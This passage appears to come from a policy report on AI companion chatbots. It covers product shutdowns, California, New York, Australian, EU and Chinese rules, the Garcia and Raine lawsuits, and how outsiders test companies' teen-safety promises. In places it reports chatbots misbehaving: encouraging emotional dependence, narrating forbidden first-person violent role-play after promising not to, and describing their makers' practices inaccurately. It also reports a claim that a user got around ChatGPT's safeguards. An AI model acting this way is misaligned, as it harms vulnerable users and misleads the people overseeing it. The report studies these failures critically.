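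Replika's case is harder because the Italian regulator was worried about children, and Luka had no reliable way to tell which users they were. Luka had good reason to act fast, but it could have explained the change the same day and offered support. Character.AI's two-hour limit is more questionable. A teenager can have a harmful conversation in ten minutes, so the company should have removed sexual and romantic characters from minors' accounts immediately and reduced access gradually only for the rest.

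A company may also call a delay compassionate when it mainly wants another month of subscriptions. To guard against this, it should publish the final date at the start and stop charging for a feature it considers unsafe.

### Support for users, and money to pay for it

Some users will be at risk of suicide when a companion disappears, whether or not the loss is the reason. If 500,000 people were still attached to GPT-4o and resembled ChatGPT users in general, about 750 of them would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Someone who confided in the companion at such moments may have nobody else to tell. A company should therefore keep its crisis protocol running until the last day and offer contact with trained people for some weeks afterwards. Character.AI gave its users a link to a help page, which is a start. A company should also acknowledge the loss plainly. Telling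 grieving users, as Kuyda did, that the product was never meant for what they used it for is likely to make them feel foolish as well as bereaved.

A failing company has little money for any of this. At Character.AI's rate of loss, three months of normal service would lose $24–27 million, most of the winning bid. A court is unlikely to make creditors pay that much to make the closure easier on users.

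A reduced service would be much cheaper. Suppose it cost $1 million a month to keep old chats readable, process exports and deletions, and pay a small support team. Three months would cost $3 million, which Character.AI could have saved in about a year by setting aside 5% of its revenue at the August 2026 rate. The company would have to put the money in a trust or buy insurance, because creditors could claim anything left in its own account. Travel companies in Europe already make similar arrangements so customers can get home if the company collapses during their holiday.

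## What does the law require of companion companies?

As of the end of 2026, a company that offers a companion only to adults has few specific legal duties. In California, it must refer suicidal users to a crisis service and disclose that the companion is AI if users might otherwise think it is human. The rules for children are much more detailed, though most of California's new ones start in July 2027. Older law on negligence and defective products also applies, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

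Fraser and colleagues sort the new rules into three kinds and argue that a good regime needs all of them. "Locks and blocks" keep some users out or stop some content. Relational measures deal with unhealthy patterns between the companion and the user. Accountability measures make the company assess its risks and answer for its failures. The table applies Fraser and colleagues' categories to the main regimes, including two laws signed after they wrote.

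| Regime | Locks and blocks | The relationship | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 (from January 2026) | Crisis referrals; limits on sexual content for known minors | AI notice if users might be misled; break reminders for known minors | Published crisis protocol; injured users can sue |
| California, Adam's Law (mostly from July 2027) | Age checks; crisis steps and content limits for children | Limits on children's time, and on flattery, romance and pressure to stay | Risk assessments, audits, penalties and family lawsuits |
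| New York (from November 2025) | Crisis referrals | AI notice at the start and every three hours, at any age | State enforcement |
| New York (from January 2027) | Age checks; bans on sexual and self-harm content for minors | Bans on posing as a friend, on flattery and on encouraging secrecy | Complaints portal; penalties of up to $25,000 per violation |
| Australia's code | Age checks or content safeguards, depending on risk | Very little | Risk assessments, reports to a regulator and large fines |
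| EU AI Act | Little specific to companions | AI notice unless obvious; ban on seriously harmful manipulation | Fines |

Adam's Law comes closest to combining all three kinds, but only for children.

### California

SB 243 sets two tiers of duties, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025). For users of any age, a company must have a protocol to prevent its companion from producing suicide or self-harm content, including referrals to a crisis service. If the company *knows* that a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. A company that avoids finding out its users' ages therefore has fewer duties.

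Adam's Law closes that loophole by requiring a company either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). If the company allows children to use its product, it must by default turn off notifications and persistent memory, and limit each child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

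The time limits in Adam's Law could affect homework as much as companionship, because the law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which probably includes ChatGPT. A 17-year-old who spends two hours revising chemistry with it may have to stop for the day unless a parent has raised the limit. But the limit covers only chatbots controlled by the same company, so a lonely teenager who uses up two hours on one company's companion can then open another company's.

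The company must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent its companion from behaving in 14 ways toward children. These include simulating romantic interest, claiming to feel emotion, encouraging reliance on the companion for emotional support, and asking for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, one bad reply doesn't automatically break it.

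If the company determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or both. It can notify a parent only if this doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm, which is a welcome protection for children in dangerous homes. The trigger is weaker than in an earlier draft, which required a notification within 12 hours if the company knew *or should have known* that the child had been discussing suicide. Now a company with a poor detector may never determine that a child is in danger, and so may never have to act.

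Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A company that negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children could owe $50 million, more than nine months of Character.AI's revenue at its August 2026 rate. Families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis response, default settings and behaviour, but only for actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

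A company that excludes children avoids nearly all of these requirements. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that it only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. SB 243 still requires it to provide crisis referrals and AI notices to adult users. California law therefore does little about companies that make adults more attached to their companions without making them better off.

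The switch from SB 243 to Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own rules on companions' behaviour don't start until 1 July. In between, California companies would have no specific statutory duty to give a known 14-year-old a break reminder or to prevent sexually explicit replies. The crisis protocol and ordinary negligence law would still apply. Responsible companies will presumably keep their existing safeguards, but legislators could have avoided the gap by keeping the old rules in force until the new ones started.

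### New York

New York's first companion law requires crisis referrals and regular reminders that the companion isn't human. It passed as part of the state budget, which took provisions from two bills, according to *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025).

It isn't clear whether this law covers ChatGPT. The law excludes tools that companies "primarily designed and marketed for" purposes such as efficiency or research, while California's law excludes bots used only for such purposes. Because the test depends on marketing, a company can easily avoid the law by calling its chatbot a productivity tool and leaving the product unchanged.

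Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026. It prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A companion may not suggest to a child that it is a real person with emotions or opinions, or that they have an actual relationship. The law also covers flattery, sexually explicit material and encouraging secrecy.

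The January draft of New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026) went further in at least one respect. It would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" when talking to minors and from using personal or health information that a child had shared more than 12 hours earlier.

The signed law seems to include something like the memory rule. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Hochul as saying at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's physical or mental health. That would protect children's privacy, but it could also make a crisis harder to recognise, as in the earlier example of the boy who had found someone to take his dog. California exempts safety information from its limits on memory. If New York's law has no similar exception, the state should add one.

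### Australia, the European Union and China

Australia's code requires a company to assess how likely its system is to generate restricted material, such as sexually explicit content or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages, control access and monitor whether these measures work. If the risk is medium, it can choose between age checks and measures that make harmful output less likely. Industry drafted the code, and the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, approves and enforces it, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million.

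The code also applies to services that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. They have to make their customers comply with Australian law, handle complaints and report to the Commissioner. This helps the regulator reach small developers abroad who build companions from downloaded models and might not respond if the regulator contacted them directly.

Fraser and colleagues rate Australia highly on locks and blocks and on accountability, but they want it to add relational measures. Australia's code would largely not cover a companion that makes users feel guilty for leaving but never produces restricted content. Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's voluntary policies the most advanced on relationships because these cover emotional reliance and respect for users' other relationships, but nobody outside the company can enforce them.

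Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious. Article 5 bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This ban could apply to a companion that threatens suicide to stop a user from leaving, but probably not to the milder "before you go" teaser.

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, a provider would have to remind users to take a break after two hours, let them leave easily and refrain from manipulating their emotions. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. The draft also included a special mode for minors and security assessments for large services. It was open for public comment, so it shows the regulator's aims more reliably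 than companies' final duties. The human takeover is the most ambitious crisis rule described here, and the base-rate problem would make it expensive. If even a tenth of the 1.2 million people in the earlier ChatGPT estimate needed one ten-minute takeover a week, the company would need about 500 full-time staff.

### Suing after someone has been harmed

Families can sue without a companion statute. In a negligence claim, they argue that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is the idea behind the Hand formula. In a product liability claim, they argue that the product had a defective design or lacked adequate warnings. Either way, they must show that the failure contributed to the harm. This is difficult after a suicide because the company can point to the person's earlier distress and other events in their life.

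The best-known ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, brought in a federal court in Florida. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but distinguished them from complaints about ideas that its characters expressed. This gives families a way to sue that doesn't require a court to hold a company liable for words alone.

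The ruling didn't establish what caused Sewell's death, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms. The settlement may have given the families what they needed, but it left other courts with no verdict on whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

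Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, in *Raine v. OpenAI*, for negligence and product liability among other claims. OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It argued that Adam had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These are the two sides' claims, not court findings. Even if the figure of 100 is right, a jury could still find the design unreasonable, on the grounds that a system that had detected the danger so often should have done more than repeat the same advice.

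States can also sue. In October 2026, eight of them accused OpenAI of violating consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults, Levy reports. The states may have an easier task than a bereaved family, since consumer protection law generally lets them challenge a deceptive practice without proving that it caused a particular death. An earlier letter from 42 attorneys general suggests one way to argue such cases. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the letter called sycophantic and delusional replies "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine people's ability to make their own choices.

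### The lack of a federal duty of care

By late October 2026, Congress had not imposed a duty of care on companion companies. Levy describes Congress as "doing little" to regulate AI, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate it either. States have kept regulating it anyway, and LaCasse counts 12 that had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July.

A company that operates nationally must follow state rules that differ in scope, age checks and penalties. It could apply the strictest version of each rule everywhere, but this fails when one state requires it to use information that another forbids it to keep. A federal law could remove such conflicts, but it could also leave users worse off if Congress replaced the state rules with weaker ones.

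### A general duty or a list of rules?

California briefly considered a general duty in Adam's Law. An amendment in August 2026 would have required a company to ensure that its companion "does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". Successive drafts on CalMatters show that the next amendment deleted this sentence, and the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) indicate that it was in the bill from 17 to 28 August.

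A general duty can cover behaviour that legislators didn't think of. Suppose a companion keeps acting hurt after an argument until a 15-year-old has used up his free messages trying to make up with it. The law's list covers asking for purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship, but this companion never asks him to buy anything. Under the deleted sentence, a prosecutor could have argued that the design created an unreasonable risk of financial harm.

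The case for a list is that companies can build and test against it. An engineer can check whether notifications are off, but what counts as an "unreasonable risk" may be unclear until a court rules. Under a broad duty, companies might remove harmless features to be safe, as critics fear.

The deletion probably matters less than it seems to. Adam's Law leaves other legal duties in place, so families can still sue for negligence. It also requires a company to reasonably mitigate any child safety risk that its own assessment identifies, which is close to a general duty. But the company decides what to assess and what counts as a risk, so a less careful company may have less to fix. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the duty also covered risks that a competent assessment would have found. That would preserve most of the list's predictability without rewarding careless assessments.

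### Are "emotional harm" and "flattery" too vague?

In April 2026, five trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Their letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), objected most strongly to the definition of harm, which included severe psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child". The associations doubted that an auditor or a court could say how such a child would react to a chatbot, because a child can be 6 or 17, and children differ greatly in resilience and support at home.

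The letter has a point about age. A remark that a 17-year-old laughs off might frighten a 7-year-old, and the enacted definition still refers to one "reasonable child" for everyone under 18. However, courts already make similar judgements when they ask how much care to expect from a child of a given age. The phrase also matters less in the final law than the letter suggests, because it mainly determines which risks a company must assess, while a family's lawsuit has to rest on a breach of more specific rules.

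Some of those rules are vague too. If a girl tells her companion that nobody else understands her and it replies, "I'm always here for you", the reply could be seen as encouraging reliance or as kindness. Regulators could help by publishing worked examples. They might treat that reply as a problem on its own but acceptable if the companion also asks who else she could talk to. New York needs such examples even more. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it is unclear under the state's new law where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

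The associations also wanted legislators to learn from SB 243 first. Their letter gave that law's start date as July 2027, but only its annual reporting duty starts then, and the rest of the law had applied since January 2026. The argument for waiting for evidence would be more persuasive if companies were publishing more of it.

Fraser and colleagues describe the first California and New York laws as command-and-control legislation, made with limited industry involvement. That description doesn't fit Adam's Law. The associations' letter had objected to punitive damages, to counting each failure as a separate violation and to letting outside researchers see audit material, and the final version dropped all three. The law kept its audits and its list of prohibited behaviour. Some of the changes were sensible, and the timing alone can't show that the letter caused them. But industry had a say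 in California as well as in Australia, where its role in drafting is explicit.

### The veto of AB 1064

California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion foreseeably *capable* of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. Its supporters included the state's paediatricians and more than two dozen organisations, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*.

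Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He seems to have been right about the wording, because even the safest model in the *CompanionSafe* tests sometimes behaved harmfully. A company can make such failures rarer but can't honestly promise that its model is incapable of them.

A supporter of a ban could reply that nobody should sell children a product that sometimes encourages self-harm, and that a ban would push companies to build something better. That is a serious argument for banning romantic companions for children, since companies can remove the romantic feature. It is a weaker argument for banning general assistants, because some teenagers who use them safely would lose access. Adam's Law takes a middle course by requiring reasonable measures against much the same behaviour.

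### Whose products do the rules leave out?

Lawmakers weakened SB 243 considerably before passing it. An early version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The final law omits this requirement, which would have applied to adults too and was the bill's most direct attempt to limit design for engagement.

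Late amendments also exempted smart speakers and some video games, limited the three-hour reminders to users known to be minors, and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, according to the California Legislature's analysis. CalMatters (2025) reported that a technology trade group that had opposed the bill came to support it, while Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight backed AB 1064 instead.

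The argument for these narrow exemptions is that a smart speaker used for tasks like setting kitchen timers doesn't need a suicide protocol. But if a company later gives the speaker a memory and a warmer personality, it will need to recognise that the exemption no longer applies.

In early 2026, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots and children. Other child safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules, including Children Now, which said the measure had "numerous loopholes". The partners halted the campaign, but the legislature built on the measure's framework when it wrote Adam's Law. A company's proposal can contain good ideas, and OpenAI knows its product better than any legislator does. The legislative process at least let opponents propose changes line by line.

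### Age checks and privacy

California's main method of checking age is a signal from the user's phone or app store, which tells the company only which of four age brackets the user is in. When someone uses a companion through a web browser, the company may need a face scan, an identity document or a cryptographic proof that shows only that the user is an adult. Eichen and Leong report that the state's proposed regulations would not accept a user's own statement of age.

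If a company doesn't know a user's age, it must treat that person as a child, so an adult who refuses an age check, such as a face scan, may be limited to two hours of use a day and no romance. New York requires companies to offer at least one way to check age without a government document, and to delete the age data afterward. California would do well to copy both rules.

### Will the rules survive in court?

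The First Amendment may be a greater threat to these laws than industry lobbying. Companies could argue that a ban on flattery or on claims of emotion restricts speech because of its content. The Assembly committee's analysis cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested in a 2024 case about social media that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system acts with less human direction. That might help California, because no employee chooses a companion's words. But Barrett wrote only for herself, and the judge in *Garcia* let Character.AI invoke its users' own right to receive speech.

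Rules about notifications and time limits are less vulnerable to legal challenge, though companies could challenge time limits too. Adam's Law contains a severability clause, so the crisis protocol could remain in force even if a court struck down the rule on flattery.

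## How can outsiders tell whether a company keeps its promises?

An outsider can check a promise only if it is clear what would break it. The table applies that test to promises from four companies. The entries for Google and xAI draw on websites and technical documents that Aaronson and Moreno searched around the end of 2025 for *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026). The companies may have changed those sources since.

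| Company | Promise | Specific enough to be found false? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Remind teenagers to take a break after 90 minutes' use within three hours | Yes |
| OpenAI | Not use romantic language with teenagers, imply that ChatGPT has feelings or encourage emotional dependence | Yes for romance, mostly for feelings; "dependence" needs a definition |
| OpenAI | Alert linked parents in "limited high-risk situations" | Hardly, without a published trigger |
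| OpenAI | Move users it estimates to be under 18 to the teen version | Hardly, because outsiders can't see the estimate |
| OpenAI | Publish under-18 test results with new models | Yes |
| Google | Follow its AI principles and its self-harm policy | No for the principles; partly for the policy |
| xAI | Have its chatbot, Grok, refuse queries that may cause harm | Hardly, because "harm" could mean almost anything |
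| Character.AI | Give users under 18 no open-ended chat | Yes, for accounts that state a child's age |
| Character.AI | Keep minors' accounts from the platform's buyer | Yes, but only by someone who can inspect the transferred data |

Small differences in wording can determine whether outsiders can test a promise. The 90-minute figure comes from NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026), while OpenAI's help pages say only that reminders "may encourage breaks". Testers whose work is described below saw no reminders in three-hour sessions in which they sent close to 400 prompts across different chats. They saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts overall, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages, so the software seems to time each chat separately. If the feature was live on those accounts, OpenAI broke the 90-minute promise, but no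 test could show that it broke the one on its help pages, because "may" doesn't commit it to encouraging breaks at all.

### Asking the companies, and asking their chatbots

Aaronson and Moreno examined four developers: OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They read each company's website and terms of use to find its policies on matters such as self-harm and personal data, and checked its technical documents for signs that engineers had acted on those policies. They then asked an older and a newer chatbot from each company the same five questions, including what protocol the chatbot follows when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm.

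The chatbots' answers often didn't match their companies' documents. xAI's website had no self-harm policy, yet Grok 4 described a detailed protocol that it follows "every single time" a risk is "genuine and imminent". The technical documents contained little about how any company turned its terms of use into training. None of the four companies named a person responsible for users' welfare, so someone who finds a problem doesn't know whom to hold to account. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that Google and OpenAI do more for users than xAI and DeepSeek, but they couldn't assess whether any of these efforts work.

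The chatbots' answers are the weakest part of this evidence, because a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its maker's practices. GPT-4o answered that OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, while GPT-5 answered that it may do so unless they opt out. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge this problem but still treat the newer models' more specific answers as a sign that companies respond to users' concerns. That may be true, but a model can describe a crisis protocol correctly and then not follow it. A more informative test is to write to the chatbot as a distressed person would and read the reply.

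### Posing as a teenager

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) took this approach with accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. The researchers also sent prompts to ChatGPT through its API, the connection software developers use, and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, according to CommBox's *Fake friend*. But teenagers use the app, which can have filters and age settings that the API lacks, so the 53% describes the model better than the app. According to Education Week (2025), OpenAI responded that some conversations start out harmless and then shift, and that it was developing better tools to detect distress.

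A year later, outsiders could test the result. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, and seven weeks later, on 7 October 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute rated it an "unacceptable risk". The institute urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a method for checking this. Testers ran a set of prompts on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts again after the launch. Three psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, so that testers could not change the standard after seeing the replies.

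| Reply to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The earlier figure of more than one missed referral in four comes from the 74%, but most of the problem predated the launch, when ChatGPT already missed 23%. The three-point fall amounts to about six replies and could easily be chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The ten-point fall in hotlines is harder to explain by chance, but the institute can't attribute it to the teen settings because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in those weeks.

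The overall figures also combine topics with very different results. On suicide and self-harm, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%, but the share giving some resource stayed at 88%. The hotline share fell from 63% to 3% on depression and rose from 4% to 58% on substance use.

The institute's clinicians found many of ChatGPT's replies clinically sound. In the tests, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play and generally didn't assist with self-harm. The "unacceptable" rating is based on a threshold rather than an average of good and bad results. The institute wants a crisis resource in at least 95% of the replies that warrant one, and ChatGPT fell short on three of the five severe harms the institute tests for. The institute has stated this threshold, though a reader may think it too strict. The rating isn't evidence of decline, because the group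 had already rated ChatGPT unacceptable for mental health support in November 2025.

OpenAI's published rules for under-18s made some failures easy to identify. They forbid first-person violent role-play even if it is "non-graphic". ChatGPT told one tester that it would keep a scene about a shooting non-graphic, then narrated it in the first person. When a tester said that friends thought the tester talked to ChatGPT too much, the reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me", which seems a fair example of encouraging dependence. The institute also objects to phrases such as "I'm glad you told me" because it says they imply feelings. That standard may be too strict, since a colder reply could discourage a teenager who has just admitted something frightening.

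Long tests can also reveal failures that nobody thought to look for. Late in one conversation with a tester who described hearing voices and going four days without sleep, ChatGPT displayed two replies for the user to choose between, as part of a product experiment.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputed the findings, and parts of its reply are persuasive. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports the company's response about the new accounts that had triggered no parental alerts. OpenAI said that parents' and teenagers' accounts need about three hours to finish linking, and that most of the testing may have taken place before then. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion but doesn't give the number in each group, which would help settle the matter.

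Even if OpenAI is right, the test was useful, because OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after reviewing the institute's draft. Before that, a parent who linked the accounts at dinner could not have known that an alert might not arrive that evening.

*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that its age-prediction system can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered as 19-year-olds, but over only seven days, so they may have stopped too early. OpenAI says that new users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in the teen version, but the testers saw no change in safeguards. Running the same test for three weeks would show whether OpenAI's explanation holds.

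Both sides have a stake in the result. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter rules, so it may be inclined to find fault. It also receives money from OpenAI, its partner on the halted ballot measure. The harsh rating suggests that the money didn't make the group more lenient here, but readers can't tell whether funding affects its ratings of other companies.

Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Google's Gemini with teen protections as high risk and Meta AI as unacceptable, and Common Sense Media rates Anthropic's Claude as moderate risk and Grok as unacceptable. These ratings shouldn't be used to rank the products, because the group tested them at different times and has since changed its methods. A chatbot with a moderate rating may also be unsuitable for some purposes. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) assessed several chatbots, including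 Claude, as support for teenagers and rated that whole use unacceptable.

### How much can a dozen tests show?

Suppose a tester tries something 12 times and it never happens. If each try is independent and has the same probability p, the chance of seeing nothing in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

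If the institute had exactly 12 new accounts, all properly linked, and saw no alerts, the true alert rate in such cases could still be as high as about 22%. If only four had been linked for long enough, the rate could be as high as 53%. The lack of alerts is still worrying, because parents would expect one far more than half the time when a child speaks explicitly of suicide.

The same formula shows how little a clean record proves when a company tests its own safeguards.

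| Tests with no failure | True failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

For more than about 30 tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 conversations, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 conversations with no failures. If one of them fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total.

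A standard of one dangerous reply in 10,000 relevant conversations isn't demanding for ChatGPT. If each of the 1.2 million people in the earlier weekly estimate had one such conversation, 120 of them would get a dangerous reply every week.

People can't run tests on this scale by hand, because 30,000 one-hour conversations would take one person about 17 years of full-time work. Software can run them in days, but then a language model has to play the user, with the weaknesses that affected *CompanionSafe* and the 30-day simulation. The tests also have to vary, because testers would learn little from 30,000 versions of the same sad message about how a companion responds to a teenager who jokes about feeling sad. When the company changes its model, the old results may no longer apply.

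Common failures are much easier to find than rare ones. If a chatbot misses 26% of warranted referrals, ten varied prompts have a 95% chance of exposing at least one miss. A small charity can therefore show that a product often fails, but hardly anyone outside the company can show that a product is safe from rare disasters.

### What does a rise in crisis referrals prove?

OpenAI had one more answer to the institute. According to Fried, it said that its own, larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period of the tests. That seems to contradict the fall from 33% to 23%, but both can be true. A count of referrals has three parts:

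referrals = (conversations that need one × share of those that get one) + referrals nobody needed

Suppose 10,000 conversations need a referral in July. The software makes one in 70% of them and makes another 1,000 by mistake, for a total of 8,000 referrals. In September, 12,000 conversations need a referral, but the software makes one in only 60% of them and makes another 2,000 by mistake. Total referrals rise to 9,200, but the number of conversations that needed a referral and didn't get one also rises, from 3,000 to 4,800.

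These figures are invented, but a similar change could well have happened. American schools reopen in August and September, which probably brings more teenagers to ChatGPT. The launch may also have moved more accounts into the under-18 group. The institute also found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that the institute's experts thought needed none.

From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year, and to describe their protocols for suicidal users. The office will publish the data. A company with ten million users that reported zero referrals would need to explain why. Less extreme figures are harder to interpret, because a rise could mean better detection, more distress, more users or more false alarms, and a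 fall is just as ambiguous.

The missing figure is how often conversations that needed a referral got one. Estimating it requires clinicians to read real conversations, including some that the detector didn't flag, because a company that checks only flagged conversations can't find the people it missed. A simple random sample would be very inefficient. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a sample of 200,000 users would include only about 300 of them. Clinicians could instead read many conversations that scored just below the detector's threshold and fewer from the rest, then weight the results to represent all users.

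### Evidence that only the company has

Only the company can take such a sample, so its own figures are valuable despite the conflict of interest. No outside tester could have produced OpenAI's estimate of how many users are at risk. But a company chooses what to measure, who grades it and whether to publish a disappointing result. OpenAI set the standard for its own 91% score on difficult conversations. It has also promised to publish under-18 test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. This should help if OpenAI keeps the same measures from one model to the next, so that readers can tell improvement from a change of test.

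Public benchmarks such as *CompanionSafe* avoid part of this problem, because anyone can run them and compare companies on the same questions. However, a company can train its model on published questions, and a benchmark usually tests a model without the app's memory, filters or age checks. Before a company releases a new companion to children in California, Adam's Law sensibly requires it to assess the risks and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If the company used no other tests, it must justify relying on benchmarks alone.

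Outside researchers could check more if companies gave them access. The Youth AI Safety Institute asks for access to products before and after release, data for building better tests, and the results of companies' internal assessments. Without access, researchers depend on invented users or on chats that volunteers donate, and people who donate their chats may differ from those who wouldn't. The drawback is privacy, since users didn't expect researchers to read what they told a companion. To protect users, researchers could study chats with names removed on the company's computers and take away only totals.

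Incident reports can reveal rare disasters that tests miss. A mother may find something in her son's chats that 30,000 simulated conversations might not produce. But reports depend on someone finding the chats, connecting them to the harm and knowing where to send them. Reports also rise after news coverage, so, like the deaths described earlier, they can show that a failure happens but not how often.

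Lawsuits can uncover what a company knew. During discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This can reveal internal warnings, rejected safeguards and full chat records. For example, Aaronson and Moreno write that ChatGPT did not encourage Adam Raine to seek professional help, while OpenAI says it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The complete transcripts would show which account is right and what else ChatGPT wrote around any such advice. But discovery takes years and usually begins only after someone has been hurt. A court may seal the documents, and a settlement can end the case before the public learns anything, as may have happened in the case over Sewell Setzer's death.

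### California's audits

Adam's Law will require companies that offer companions to children to let independent auditors examine them regularly. Under the enacted text on GovBuddy, each company must have an audit by January 2029, or before its first launch if later, and another every two years. It also needs one before any major change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children.

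The auditor gets access to all documents reasonably needed for the audit, though the company may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. The report must describe the company's policies, the testing behind its safeguards and any material departures from the law. It must also assess whether the company has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them enough authority. This assessment could partly fill the gap that Aaronson and Moreno found, although the law doesn't require the company to publish the names of those staff.

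An auditor can meet these requirements without testing the companion. The law defines the audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems", and the auditor can describe tests that the company ran itself. A company could have an excellent written procedure for crisis referrals and a chatbot that fails to make a quarter of the referrals it should. Regulators should expect auditors to test the companion with their own conversations, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did.

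The public will see only a high-level summary of the audit, which the company must post on its website within 90 days of receiving the report. The company sends a fuller summary to the state's attorney general, who can ask for the report itself only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an audit may contain details of private conversations or explain how filters work in a way that would help people get around them. Staff may also speak more frankly to an auditor who won't publish what they say. But these reasons don't justify hiding failure rates. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the June 2026 version of the bill would have required annual audits and let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data. That would have let people outside the company and the state check the findings while protecting users' privacy.

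Until 2032, the audits also don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. In August 2026, Character.AI was earning revenue at a rate of about $64 million a year, so it would be exempt even if it let children chat again. Smaller companies find audits harder to afford, but the exemption will probably cover most apps built specifically for companionship, while general assistants from the largest companies get audited.

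Incident reporting has no such exemption. From July 2027, a company that allows children to use its companion must let other people, such as a teacher or a grandparent, report dangers directly to the company. By January 2028, the attorney general must also open a channel for complaints. This matters because the law doesn't require companies to pass on or publish the reports they receive. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its companion, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years, so the evidence is more likely to still exist if the family sues.

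### What would a checkable promise look like?

"We take teen safety seriously" can't be tested. A promise that outsiders can check needs five things: a named harm, a measure, a threshold, a tester outside the company and a consequence. Here is one that OpenAI could make about missed referrals:

- **Harm:** a teenager in crisis gets no help from ChatGPT in finding support.
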